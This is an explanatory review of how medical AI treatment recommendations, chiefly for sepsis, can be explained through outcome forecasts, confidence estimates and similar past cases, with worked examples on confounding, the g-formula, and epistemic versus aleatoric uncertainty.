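# Explaining medical AI recommendations with outcome forecasts, confidence estimates and similar past cases

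## Treatment advice from AI and what checking it involves

Some medical AI systems recommend a treatment for an individual patient, while others only detect a disease or estimate a risk. The clinician still decides whether to act on the recommendation. Designers have tried to make that decision easier by also showing the probable outcome of each treatment option, an estimate of how sure the system is, or the records of similar past patients. Much of the research on these additions concerns sepsis, a dangerous response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that more than 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year.

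One patient in their study, renamed Ruth Silva, came from real hospital records. She was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with undiagnosed sepsis and low blood pressure. To raise blood pressure, doctors mainly give either fluid into a vein, which fills the circulation, or a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that tightens the blood vessels. An AI system recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. The clinicians who had treated her gave more fluid and left the vasopressor unchanged, as did most of the senior physicians who judged her case without seeing AI advice.

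Either choice is defensible, because both treatments can cause harm. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that excess fluid can collect in the lungs and that vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. The benefit of fluid is also less certain than its routine use suggests. Araghi's (2026) physiology review, *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, estimates that in about half of unstable intensive care patients, the heart would not pump more blood if they got more fluid at that moment.

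Before overruling the advice for Ruth Silva, a doctor who disagrees with it might want to know which of her measurements led to the recommendation and what would probably happen to her over the next hours and days on more vasopressor or on more fluid. The doctor might also want a confidence estimate for the recommendation, and a record of what clinicians did for similar patients and how those patients fared. Each of these answers requires a different calculation, and a system that can identify the measurements may not be able to provide the rest.

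### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

The advice for Ruth Silva came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, the best-known system of its kind, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician recommends doses, while other AI tools for the same decision have narrower aims. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, lists forecasts of how much fluid a patient will need and estimates of whether the patient will respond to it. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work out which action to take in each situation from sequences of actions and their eventual rewards. It learned entirely from past records, without treating any patients.

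The researchers started from 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80% of them for training. They divided each record into four-hour steps and collected 48 variables for each step, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatments given. A clustering algorithm then sorted these snapshots into 750 groups with similar measurements within each group, called "states". The rest of the calculation uses only the patient's current state, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, however they reached it.

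The researchers simplified treatments in a similar way. They defined five levels of fluid (none, plus four ranges that each cover a quarter of the doses clinicians had given). They did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.

Then they counted. For every state and every combination, they tallied how often patients had moved to each other state four hours later, and they treated these frequencies as probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which keeps the system from recommending things that clinicians almost never did. A patient's course ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. From these ingredients the algorithm computed a value, Q, for each treatment combination *a* in each state *s*:

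Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward on arrival (zero until the course ends), and V is the value of the best combination in s′. The factor 0.99 makes distant outcomes count slightly less than near ones. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary treatment for each state, computes the values, switches each state to its best-valued combination, and repeats the last two steps until the treatments stop changing. It then recommends the combination with the highest Q.

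As an invented example, suppose that after a certain dose 90% of patients in a state moved to a state worth 60, and the other 10% to a state worth −20. The dose is then worth 0.99 × (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 20), or about 51. If another dose in that state is worth 49, the system recommends the first one, but the recommendation alone doesn't show how close the two values were. Sivaraman's team noticed that the AI Clinician often gave several doses similar scores when they displayed the values for all 25 combinations side by side.

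A value can also be read as a survival forecast. Ignoring the 0.99 discount factor, a value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of being alive at 90 days, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Every recommendation therefore contains a forecast, but it is an average over all patients in the state and covers only survival at 90 days, not details such as tomorrow's kidney function or blood pressure at noon. It also assumes that the patient will get the best-valued treatment at every later step, whatever the doctors actually do.

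On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Its developers estimated that its choices had a higher value than the doctors', though critics dispute this. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) called it a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Seven years later, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, hospitals had adopted no treatment recommender of this type for sepsis, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide.

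### What feature attribution leaves out

The most common way to explain an AI output is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, measures how much the output changes when an input is added, averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs.

Even this is awkward with the AI Clinician, because the system looks up the dose from the patient's state instead of computing it directly from her measurements. Sivaraman's team therefore explained why a patient was assigned to her state. For each of the 750 states, they trained a classifier to predict whether a patient belonged in it, applied SHAP to that classifier, and showed doctors the five variables that mattered most. From such a chart, a doctor can learn that, say, low blood pressure and poor kidney function placed the patient in her state. The chart does not explain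 the comparison between fluid and vasopressor, which happens afterwards in the table of values. The original 2018 paper gave an even coarser explanation, a ranking of the inputs that best predicted whether patients in general would get each drug. The AI Clinician's developers later agreed that this ranking gave no insight into the advice for an individual patient.

Even perfectly faithful attribution scores would tell a doctor only how much weight the model gave each laboratory value. They would not show whether Ruth Silva would do better on vasopressor than on fluid, because a model can weigh sensible inputs and still get it wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker to the extent that it lets them verify that a particular recommendation is correct, which feature attributions typically do not. Fok and Weld do allow that a chart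 can expose an obvious mismatch, such as heavy weight on an irrelevant variable, which gives the user a reason to disregard the advice. But a chart that looks reasonable is no evidence that the dose is right. In an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that adding a simple attribution to the AI Clinician's advice moved prescriptions no further than the advice alone.

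### Why treatment advice is harder to check than a diagnosis

Treatment advice for sepsis cannot be checked against a correct answer in the way a diagnosis often can. If an AI system flags a tumour on a scan, a biopsy can show whether the system was right, and where no such test exists, a panel of specialists can often agree on a label. Developers use these answers to train the system, and researchers use them to score the people who work with it.

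The most basic reason treatment advice is hard to check is that each patient gets one treatment at a time. Ruth Silva's record shows what happened after her doctors gave more fluid. What would have happened on more vasopressor is a counterfactual outcome, which nobody can observe. Whether she lived or died, the result might have been the same on the other treatment. Clinical trials get around this by comparing groups, and they can show that one strategy works better than another on average, but the doctor at the bedside still can't know which is better for this patient.

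The doctor also can't simply defer to expert consensus, because guidelines differ. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest *at least* 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients whose organs are getting too little blood, and rate the evidence as low-certainty. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, as Araghi notes, suggests *up to* 30 millilitres per kilogram. For patients who need more help after that first dose, the Surviving Sepsis guidelines accept either a generous or a sparing approach to fluid, depending on the patient.

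Clinicians still disagreed about how to treat early septic shock after a large trial in 2026. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, either to early vasopressors with restricted fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid in the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). Among the clinicians who commented on the published abstract, an infectious disease specialist thought the debate could now be put aside. An intensive care specialist said the trial was too small to detect an important difference in deaths, and still thought early fluid might be much better for survival. Peter Jones, who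 led the study in New Zealand, concluded in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient. That is a fair reading of the result, and it leaves the treating clinician to decide which patient should get which treatment.

Treatment advice is also harder to check because treatment involves a series of decisions. A diagnosis is usually one judgement at one moment, whereas a doctor treating sepsis gives a drug, watches its effect, and adjusts. The blood pressure at noon reflects the fluid given at eight o'clock and also limits what the doctor can sensibly do next. In the data used for the AI Clinician, the average patient had about 14 four-hour steps, each with its own dosing decision, and a single outcome at the end. If the patient dies, it is very hard to tell which decision was a mistake,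 or whether any was.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementary performance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice mostly ask whether they rely on it in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. How often a person agrees with the system is a poor measure of either. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will make few errors, but isn't distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and will accept both.

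According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), novices are more prone to over-rely on AI advice because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may discard advice that would have helped them.

A stricter test is complementary performance, which *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) defines as the human and the AI together doing better than either would alone. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 75. A doctor who follows every recommendation improves to 80 but adds nothing to the system's performance. If the doctor corrects 10 of the system's 20 errors but overrules 4 correct recommendations, the pair scores 86. If the doctor corrects the same 10 errors but overrules 15 correct recommendations, the score falls to 75, the same as the doctor working alone. An explanation therefore has to make people trust the advice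 more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

These calculations require someone to mark each recommendation right or wrong. Researchers can do this in a diagnostic experiment, and they can plant errors to see who notices. Sivaraman's team didn't know the correct treatments for the sepsis cases, so they compared each doctor's choice with the AI's recommendation, the treatment the patient had actually received, and the majority choice of senior physicians who saw no AI advice. In Ruth Silva's case, the treatment she received matched the senior physicians' choice but conflicted with the AI's recommendation. A doctor who followed the AI in her case may have relied on it too much, or may have been the only one to get her treatment right, and the researchers could not tell which. A doctor could also accept the extra vasopressor and give fluid as well, which a count of accepted and rejected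 recommendations doesn't capture.

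## Forecasting what each treatment would lead to

Doctors who disagree about how to treat a patient like Ruth Silva usually disagree about what the treatment would do. One expects more fluid to raise her blood pressure, while another expects it to collect in her lungs. An outcome forecast addresses that disagreement directly by predicting what would happen to her under each option, such as her blood pressure in four hours or her chance of leaving hospital alive.

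### Why clinicians might want forecasts

Clinicians already choose treatments by their expected outcomes, so they know how to use a forecast. *CarePre* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision-support system designed with two senior physicians in China. Both physicians wanted it to estimate the outcome of each treatment plan. One said this would help most in complex cases with several plausible plans, and that patients would find a decision easier to understand if they could see its expected outcome.

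Forecasts also leave the value judgement to the people who should make it. The AI Clinician's rewards depend only on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, so the priority given to survival is already built into its advice. Clinical teams don't always agree on how much survival should count against other outcomes. For *Unremarkable AI* (2019), Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman interviewed staff at three American hospitals who help decide which patients get a ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that supports the heart. Nurse practitioners and other non-physician staff gave more weight to quality of life after the operation, and they thought cardiologists had incentives to implant the device in more patients and in sicker ones. With separate forecasts of survival and quality of life after surgery, a team could at least see how much of its disagreement is about facts rather than values.

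The argument I find hardest to replace with any other kind of explanation is that a forecast can turn out wrong.

Doctors can check an outcome forecast against what later happens to the patient, which they can't do with a feature attribution because it makes no prediction about her. If a system predicts that a patient's blood pressure will recover by noon on a given dose, the doctor knows by noon whether it did. One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted risk was accurate, but over many patients the predicted risks should match how often the event happens. One of the three heart-pump hospitals had shown a survival model's predictions in its weekly meetings for a year, with a nurse practitioner entering every patient's data. The cardiologists dropped the model after two journal articles reported that its risks were badly calibrated.

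This check covers only the treatment the patient receives. If Ruth Silva gets fluid, her blood pressure at noon tests the fluid forecast but not the vasopressor forecast. For the vasopressor forecast, the doctor depends entirely on how the developers derived it from past patients.

### What the forecast estimates

Let *h* stand for everything in the patient's record up to now, and *a* for a planned treatment. The target is

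E[Y(a) | h]

Here Y(a) is the outcome at a chosen future time if the patient follows plan *a*, and E[… | h] is the average over all patients with history *h*. For an outcome such as death, the average is a risk. The plan can cover several steps, such as a vasopressor dose now, the same dose in four hours and a lower one in eight. *Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data* (2026) sets up the problem in the same way, using the Rubin Causal Model, in which every patient has one potential outcome for each treatment scenario and the effect of a treatment is the difference between these outcomes.

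An ordinary prediction model instead estimates the average outcome among patients with that history who *actually received* the treatment. The two quantities differ if the history omits something that led doctors to treat and also affected the outcome. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 200 patients, half with severe disease and half with mild disease, and its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

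| Disease | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

Treated patients did better than untreated ones among both the severe and the mild cases. The drug looks harmful only in the totals, where 34% of treated patients died, against 22% of untreated ones. This is because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases, compared with only 20 of the 100 untreated.

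To remove this confounding, an analyst can calculate the risk of death if all 200 patients had received the drug and if none had. Half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. With the drug, their risks are 40% and 10%, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. Without it, their risks are 50% and 15%, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%. The drug therefore lowers the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points, although it appeared to raise the risk by 12 points in the crude comparison.

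These adjusted figures suit a hospital deciding on a general policy. A doctor who knows that her patient's case is severe needs the figures for severe patients, which are 40% with the drug and 50% without it. But if the system's input leaves out severity, the best unadjusted forecast it can make from these records is 34% with the drug and 22% without it, and the doctor will withhold a drug that helps.

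### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The adjusted figures are correct only if consistency, no unmeasured confounding and support all hold.

Consistency means the treatment in the records is the same one the forecast describes. It fails when one label covers different treatments. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level, for instance, covers the top quarter of the doses that clinicians had given. A forecast for that level describes a mixture of large and very large doses, but a doctor has to order a specific dose.

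The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctors' choice of treatment was unrelated to prognosis. In the example, severity must be the only factor related to prognosis that influenced who got the drug. Suppose the doctors also withheld the drug from severe patients who looked close to death, without recording this. Then the 20 untreated severe patients were sicker than the 80 treated ones, and the calculation would count a difference that existed before treatment as a benefit of the drug.

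Support requires enough records of similar patients under each treatment option. The 50% risk for untreated severe patients comes from only 20 people. If the doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, the records would not show what happens to such patients without treatment. A neural network would still produce a figure by extrapolating from the mild patients, and it would look like any other forecast on the screen. Researchers disagree about how often hospital records satisfy these assumptions.

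Even where all three hold, they don't reveal what would have happened to a particular patient whose outcome is already in the record. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) separates that backward-looking question from forecasting. Suppose one of the untreated severe patients has died, and her family asks whether the drug would have saved her. In the records, 50 of every 100 severe patients die without the drug and 40 die with it, which fits two possibilities equally well. The drug may save 10 of the 50 who would die without it and harm nobody, in which case the chance that it would have saved her is 10 in 50, or 20%. Or it may save all 50 but kill 40 of the 50 who would otherwise live, in which case the chance is 100%.

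To get a single answer, Tsirtsis and colleagues add an assumption called counterfactual stability. In this example, it means that a drug which improves the odds of survival would not kill someone who survived without it, so the answer is 20%. Neither more records nor a randomised trial could confirm the assumption, because they show only how many patients die on each treatment. Tsirtsis and colleagues use their method to review completed courses of treatment and find a few decisions that, if changed, could have led to a better result. Many papers also call forecasts "counterfactual", but a forecast of 40% against 50% does not need this assumption.

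### When one decision follows another

The simple adjustment no longer works when doctors change the treatment in response to its effects, as they do in sepsis.

Suppose 1,000 patients get a first dose of a drug, and 60% of them improve. If they then get a second dose, 15% of those who improved and 45% of the others die. Doctors mostly repeat the dose for patients who are still doing badly, so they give it to 100 of the 600 who improved and 300 of the 400 who did not. Of the 400 patients who get two doses, 15 + 135 = 150 die, or 37.5%. This is too high as a forecast for a new patient whose doctor plans to give both doses, because three quarters of the patients who got two doses had not improved after the first, while a new patient has only a 40% chance of not improving.

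The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986, corrects this by following the plan forward in time. After the first dose, 60% of patients improve and 40% do not, and all of them get the second dose:

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 45% = 27%

For the plan of never treating, suppose that 30% improve on their own, and that without treatment 20% of the improved patients and 55% of the others then die:

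0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 55% = 44.5%

In general, for a plan with treatments a₁ and a₂,

E[Y(a₁, a₂) | h] = Σ P(x | h, a₁) × E[Y | h, a₁, x, a₂]

The sum is over every condition *x* the patient might be in after the first treatment. P is the probability of reaching that condition, and the last term is the expected outcome for patients who reached it and then got the second treatment. Longer plans repeat the same step.

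Comparing patients with the same response to the first dose, as the earlier example did with severity, would underestimate the plan's benefit. Among patients who improved, the risks are 15% with treatment and 20% without, a gap of 5 points. Among the others, the gap is 10 points. The plan's full benefit is 17.5 points because the drug also moves patients from the unimproved group to the improved one, which a comparison within each group leaves out. An analyst still has to account for improvement because it affects the next treatment decision, but can't hold it fixed because it also results from the previous one.

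The assumptions are harder to meet for longer plans. There must be no unmeasured confounding at any of the decisions, and the number of patients who followed each plan falls quickly. With the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, a doctor can choose among 625 plans for the next two steps and 15,625 for the next three. The Boston data contained 17,083 admissions. If doctors had spread their choices evenly, each three-step plan would have had about one patient, even before matching patients on how ill they were. The AI Clinician avoids this problem by assuming that only the patient's current state matters, which lets it count transitions one step at a time.

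### Sequence models

Real histories contain dozens of measurements at every step, so hardly any two patients have the same history, and a table like the one above is impossible. Researchers instead train neural networks on sequences of measurements and treatments. The networks differ mainly in how they deal with confounding.

Recurrent marginal structural networks, which date from 2018, weight patients during training. One network estimates how likely doctors were to give each treatment, given the patient's history. Another learns to forecast outcomes, counting patients more heavily if they got a treatment that was unlikely for them. In the 200-patient example, doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. They gave it to 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted group then has 100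 severe and 100 mild patients, with 40 + 10 = 50 deaths, so the risk is 25%, as before.

However, a few unusual patients can dominate the estimate. The two treated mild patients who died count as ten deaths, and a third such death would raise the estimated risk from 25% to 27.5%. The weights also multiply with each treatment decision, so a patient whose doctors made a one-in-five choice three times in a row counts as 125 people. Developers can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the confounding.

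Instead of using weights, the counterfactual recurrent network (2020) compresses each patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation. It is trained so that the representation helps predict the outcome but makes it hard for a second network to predict which treatment the patient got next. The reasoning is that if treated and untreated patients have similar representations, their outcomes can be compared fairly. The causal transformer (2022) has the same aim but uses the type of network that underlies language models, which handles long histories better.

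This balancing defeats its purpose if it goes too far. In the 200-patient example, severity is the only clue to who got the drug, so a representation that completely hides the treatment must drop severity, and the forecasts return to the crude 34% and 22%. *CAETC* (2026), a more recent method, addresses this loss of information by training the network so that the original inputs can be partly recovered from the representation. *CAETC* reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

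G-Net, from 2021, applies the g-formula by simulation. A network learns to predict the next set of measurements from the history and the treatment. To make a forecast, the program draws one plausible set of measurements for the next step, applies the planned treatment, draws again, and continues to the end of the plan. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Under the two-dose plan above, about 600 of 1,000 simulated patients would improve and about 270 would die.

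Simulation suits a display because each run is a complete course, with a blood pressure at noon and a kidney value the next morning. It can also follow a rule, such as raising the vasopressor whenever blood pressure falls below a set level, which is closer to how doctors work than a fixed list of doses. But each step starts from the previous step's prediction, so errors can build up. IGC-Net (2026) works through the g-formula backwards. In the two-dose example, it would start with the final risks of 15% and 45%, then learn their average for patients who start with the first dose. This gives 27% without simulating any measurements in between.

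Most of these forecasting methods must be trained again for each group of patients. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) presents a network that doesn't need this. A user supplies records of how some past patients fared over time, the new patient's history and a treatment plan, and the network returns the possible outcomes with their probabilities. For plans with several steps, it applies a one-step forecast repeatedly. *Causal Diffusion Models*, mentioned above, adapts the technique behind many image generators to produce a full range of possible outcomes, from which a system can compute prediction intervals. The full range is useful when an average would hide two very different results, for instance if most patients recover on a drug and a few collapse.

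Some generative models continue a patient's timeline without trying to isolate the effect of treatment. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) models patients who see clinicians periodically. Its inputs at each visit include test results, treatments and a numerical summary of written exchanges with the patient. According to the paper, the model does not adjust for confounding. Such a model may predict very well what usually follows a prescription in the records and still give the wrong answer about whether to prescribe.

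Measuring accuracy on real patients can't expose this error, because researchers can check only the forecast for the treatment each patient received. To check forecasts for the other treatments, they use simulated patients, whose course they can rerun from the same moment with a different drug. Researchers tested the prior-fitted network on both simulated patients and real records. Simulations show whether a method handles the confounding built into them, but in a hospital nobody knows all the confounders.

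### What the clinician sees

Yang and colleagues designed a program for the weekly meetings where heart-pump teams discuss candidates. It would prepare a slide for each patient, with a small chart of predicted survival at the top right and a note of the most likely causes of death. The researchers wanted the team to pass over the chart when it matched their own view and to slow down when it didn't. The hospitals would not allow forecasts for current patients, so the researchers used two made-up cases. They interviewed 17 members of the heart-pump teams and showed the design in meetings at two of the hospitals.

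Clinicians drew opposite conclusions from the same survival estimate. Some thought it meant that a pump would be futile, and others that the patient needed one immediately, before things got worse. When one forecast gave a life expectancy of 21 days after an implant "now", a clinician asked whether the team could just wait. That forecast alone isn't enough to decide. An expected 21 days with a pump might justify operating on someone who would otherwise die tomorrow, but it is a terrible prospect for someone who would live a year without one. Sivaraman and colleagues later described the display as survival curves conditioned on the implant decision, but the reactions that Yang and colleagues report concern survival after an implant. To choose, a team needs a forecast for each option, starting from the same date.

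The clinicians' other questions were also central to the definition. One asked whether the forecast showed what would happen despite the team's best efforts, or in other words, which later treatments it assumed. Many wanted to know which risk factors they could change. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and cause with umbrellas, which predict rain, though taking them away won't keep people dry. The clinicians agreed that this difference was essential, but they also seemed to believe that any proper statistical tool would already account for it.

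CarePre shows why that belief is risky. Its users can add, delete or move treatments in a patient's record, or change the time between them, and the predicted risks of future diagnoses update immediately. A cardiologist with more than 20 years of experience added several drugs to a patient's record, and the predicted risk of heart failure fell. It rose when he deleted furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and rose again when he delayed the patient's insulin. These changes agreed with his medical knowledge, and he judged the predictions correct.

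However, the model behind the display predicts the next diagnosis from past events, and Jin and colleagues don't describe adjusting its what-if forecasts for confounding. A prescription in the record is also evidence of how ill the patient was, so deleting it produces a new risk that mixes the drug's effect with the doctors' reasons for prescribing it. The model scored an AUC of 0.83 when tested on predicting heart and circulatory diseases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it ranks every patient who develops the disease above every patient who doesn't. That is a respectable score, but the test used real records, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are for edited ones.

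A lung specialist who tried the system missed this problem. The display indicated that heparin, a blood thinner, lowered the patient's risk of obstructive chronic bronchitis. He was sceptical because he knew of no direct effect. He then looked at similar patients, saw that those who had received heparin did not have the disease while the others did, and took this as confirmation. This was weak confirmation at best, because the similar patients came from the same hospital's records. If doctors there had reasons to give heparin to patients with healthier lungs, both displays would have shown the same pattern.

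*DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the comparison that the heart-pump teams lacked. It describes a digital twin, a simulation of an individual patient, for people with throat cancer who are about to have radiation therapy. The system covers three yes-or-no decisions: chemotherapy before radiation, chemotherapy during radiation, and neck surgery. For the chosen decision, the screen shows five-year curves with and without the treatment for survival, tumour control and spread to other organs, with shaded bands for uncertainty. Tables give the risks at two and five years, along with harms such as needing a feeding tube. Oncologists told the designers that most users would mainly want the survival curves, and the designers moved much of the rest into optional panels.

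DITTO also draws a second set of curves from similar past patients, after matching treated and untreated ones on how likely they were to get the treatment. In one test case, the two sets differed widely. The simulation estimated the patient's chance of survival at 89%, with a narrow uncertainty band, but only 40% of the similar patients had survived two years, and none of those who got chemotherapy during radiation had survived five years. The clinician had already noticed, in a chart of feature attributions, that the patient's race added 33 percentage points to the recommendation for chemotherapy. The group then changed only the recorded race, from African American to white. This reversed the recommendation, which came from a model that imitates past physicians. The similar patients that DITTO now found had also survived at much higher rates.

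On patients held back from training, DITTO's survival forecasts had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, so they barely separated those who would die from those who would live. A doctor who saw only the simulated curve would have had little reason to doubt it. The developers had only 389 patients for training. DITTO can also recommend the treatments with the best simulated outcomes, and in that mode it usually proposed chemotherapy before radiation but not during it, contrary to standard practice. Wentzel and colleagues attribute this largely to confounding and to a lack of detail about how patients' health changed during treatment.

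Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, present a system with a more ambitious display. It shows projections for the treatment options side by side and generates a report that ranks up to ten of them, with charts of how the patient's measurements would develop. The system averages five separately trained networks' predictions of the patient's next state. It does more than CarePre to address the assumptions, by excluding treatments that past doctors would rarely have given to such a patient and by using a rival network that tries to guess the treatment, much as the counterfactual recurrent network does. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these steps cannot remove bias from unmeasured confounders.

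To keep long simulations stable, the simulation allows each measurement to change by at most 5% of its range per step. A simulated patient can therefore decline gradually but cannot suddenly collapse. This would be a serious omission in intensive care, and a user would not notice it on a chart.

The sample report also lacks much of what makes forecasts attractive. For a 50-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, it ranks a combination of two chemotherapy drugs first, with a predicted response score of 0.0086 relative to a reference treatment. Nothing that happens to this patient could show that the score was too high, whereas a doctor could compare a two-year survival forecast with what happens over the next two years.

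On records of 587 women with ovarian cancer, the system's choices had a predicted benefit of 33.26, compared with 14.06 for the best competing method. But the learned simulation calculated this benefit, so if it overestimates a drug's benefit, a system could score higher by choosing that drug. Qin and colleagues also compared the advice with the actual treatment in five cases, and the two matched in all five. Two of the five women still had tumours at the recorded follow-up. The matches show that the advice stays within normal practice, though the doctors had chosen the same treatments without it.

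## Stating how confident each forecast is

In the 200-patient example, severely ill patients had a 40% risk of death with the drug and a 50% risk without it. The first figure comes from 80 patients and the second from 20. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 51% for the treated patients and from about 30% to 70% for the untreated ones. A doctor who sees only "40%" and "50%" can't tell that the second figure is less certain, or that the records are also compatible with the drug raising the risk of death.

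A neural network's own probability is a poor warning that an option lacks support. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. It often assigned a probability of about 99% to a shirt being an eight. Fan (2025) points out in *Position Paper* that feature attributions do not give this warning either.

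A confidence estimate can also be wrong. DITTO, the throat-cancer system, showed a narrow confidence band around a survival estimate that conflicted with the records of similar patients. How reliable such a band is depends on which sources of error its developers accounted for.

### What more records would settle

Some uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too few relevant records and shrinks as data accumulate. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from variation among patients whose recorded histories look the same. Even a doctor who knows that a patient's risk of death is exactly 40% can't tell whether that patient will die.

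Delaney and colleagues give the usual way of separating the two:

Var(Y | x) = Var(E[Y | x, θ]) + E[Var(Y | x, θ)]

Here x is the patient's record, Y is the outcome, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which can never be determined completely from the data. The first term, the epistemic part, measures how far the forecasts of equally plausible models differ. The second is the spread of outcomes under each model, averaged over the models. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p under a given model, that spread is p(1 − p).

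Suppose five models forecast the risk of death for two patients.

| Patient | Five forecasts | Average | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38%, 39%, 40%, 41%, 42% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.2398 |
| B | 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% | 40% | 0.0520 | 0.1880 |

Both patients have an average forecast of 40% and a total variance of 0.24, so a display showing only the average would make them look the same. The models agree about patient A, and more records would change almost nothing. They disagree so much about patient B that the doctor should give that forecast little weight.

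In practice, aleatoric uncertainty is often the larger part. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) forecasts lung inflammation after radiotherapy, and *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) forecasts dry mouth. Each paper used two groups of patients, and aleatoric uncertainty was larger in all four groups. Both papers also found the most uncertainty for patients with a predicted risk near 50%, partly because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

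Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the variation that remains among patients who look alike on the recorded measurements, so a new measurement may reduce it by telling them apart. For example, if a model isn't given a patient's lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, a blood test might reduce the uncertainty, even though a million more records without lactate would not.

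### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

The five models in the table form an ensemble, which is the simplest way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Developers train several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the patients, and treat disagreement among their forecasts as a sign of that uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, uses one network and repeats the forecast several times, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time.

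Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are all trained on the same records and so miss the same information. Without data on severity, every model trained on the 200-patient example would tend towards the misleading forecasts of 34% with the drug and 22% without it. With enough patients, the models would agree almost perfectly on those figures, and the display would show high confidence in the wrong choice.

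A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by links, where each link stands for a probabilistic dependence. (A Bayesian *neural* network is a neural network with a range of possible values for each parameter.) Developers can build many Bayesian networks from resampled patients and measure confidence in each link by how often it appears. *Modeling of Radiation Pneumonitis after Lung Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy* (2015) did this with 50 networks. Eleven of 19 possible links were statistically significant, with a mean confidence of 0.57, whereas chance could explain values up to 0.29. The ensemble reached an AUC of 0.99 on resampled patients from the original group, but at best 0.8 on patients from elsewhere. Resampling only measures how much results vary within one group of patients, so it can't predict how different the next group will be.

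Gaussian processes assume that patients with similar measurements and doses will have similar outcomes. The forecast range is narrow when the new case is close to past cases and widens as it gets further from them. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) uses Gaussian processes to fill in missing vital signs and laboratory values while tracking the uncertainty of the filled-in values, and feeds the results to a sepsis detector.

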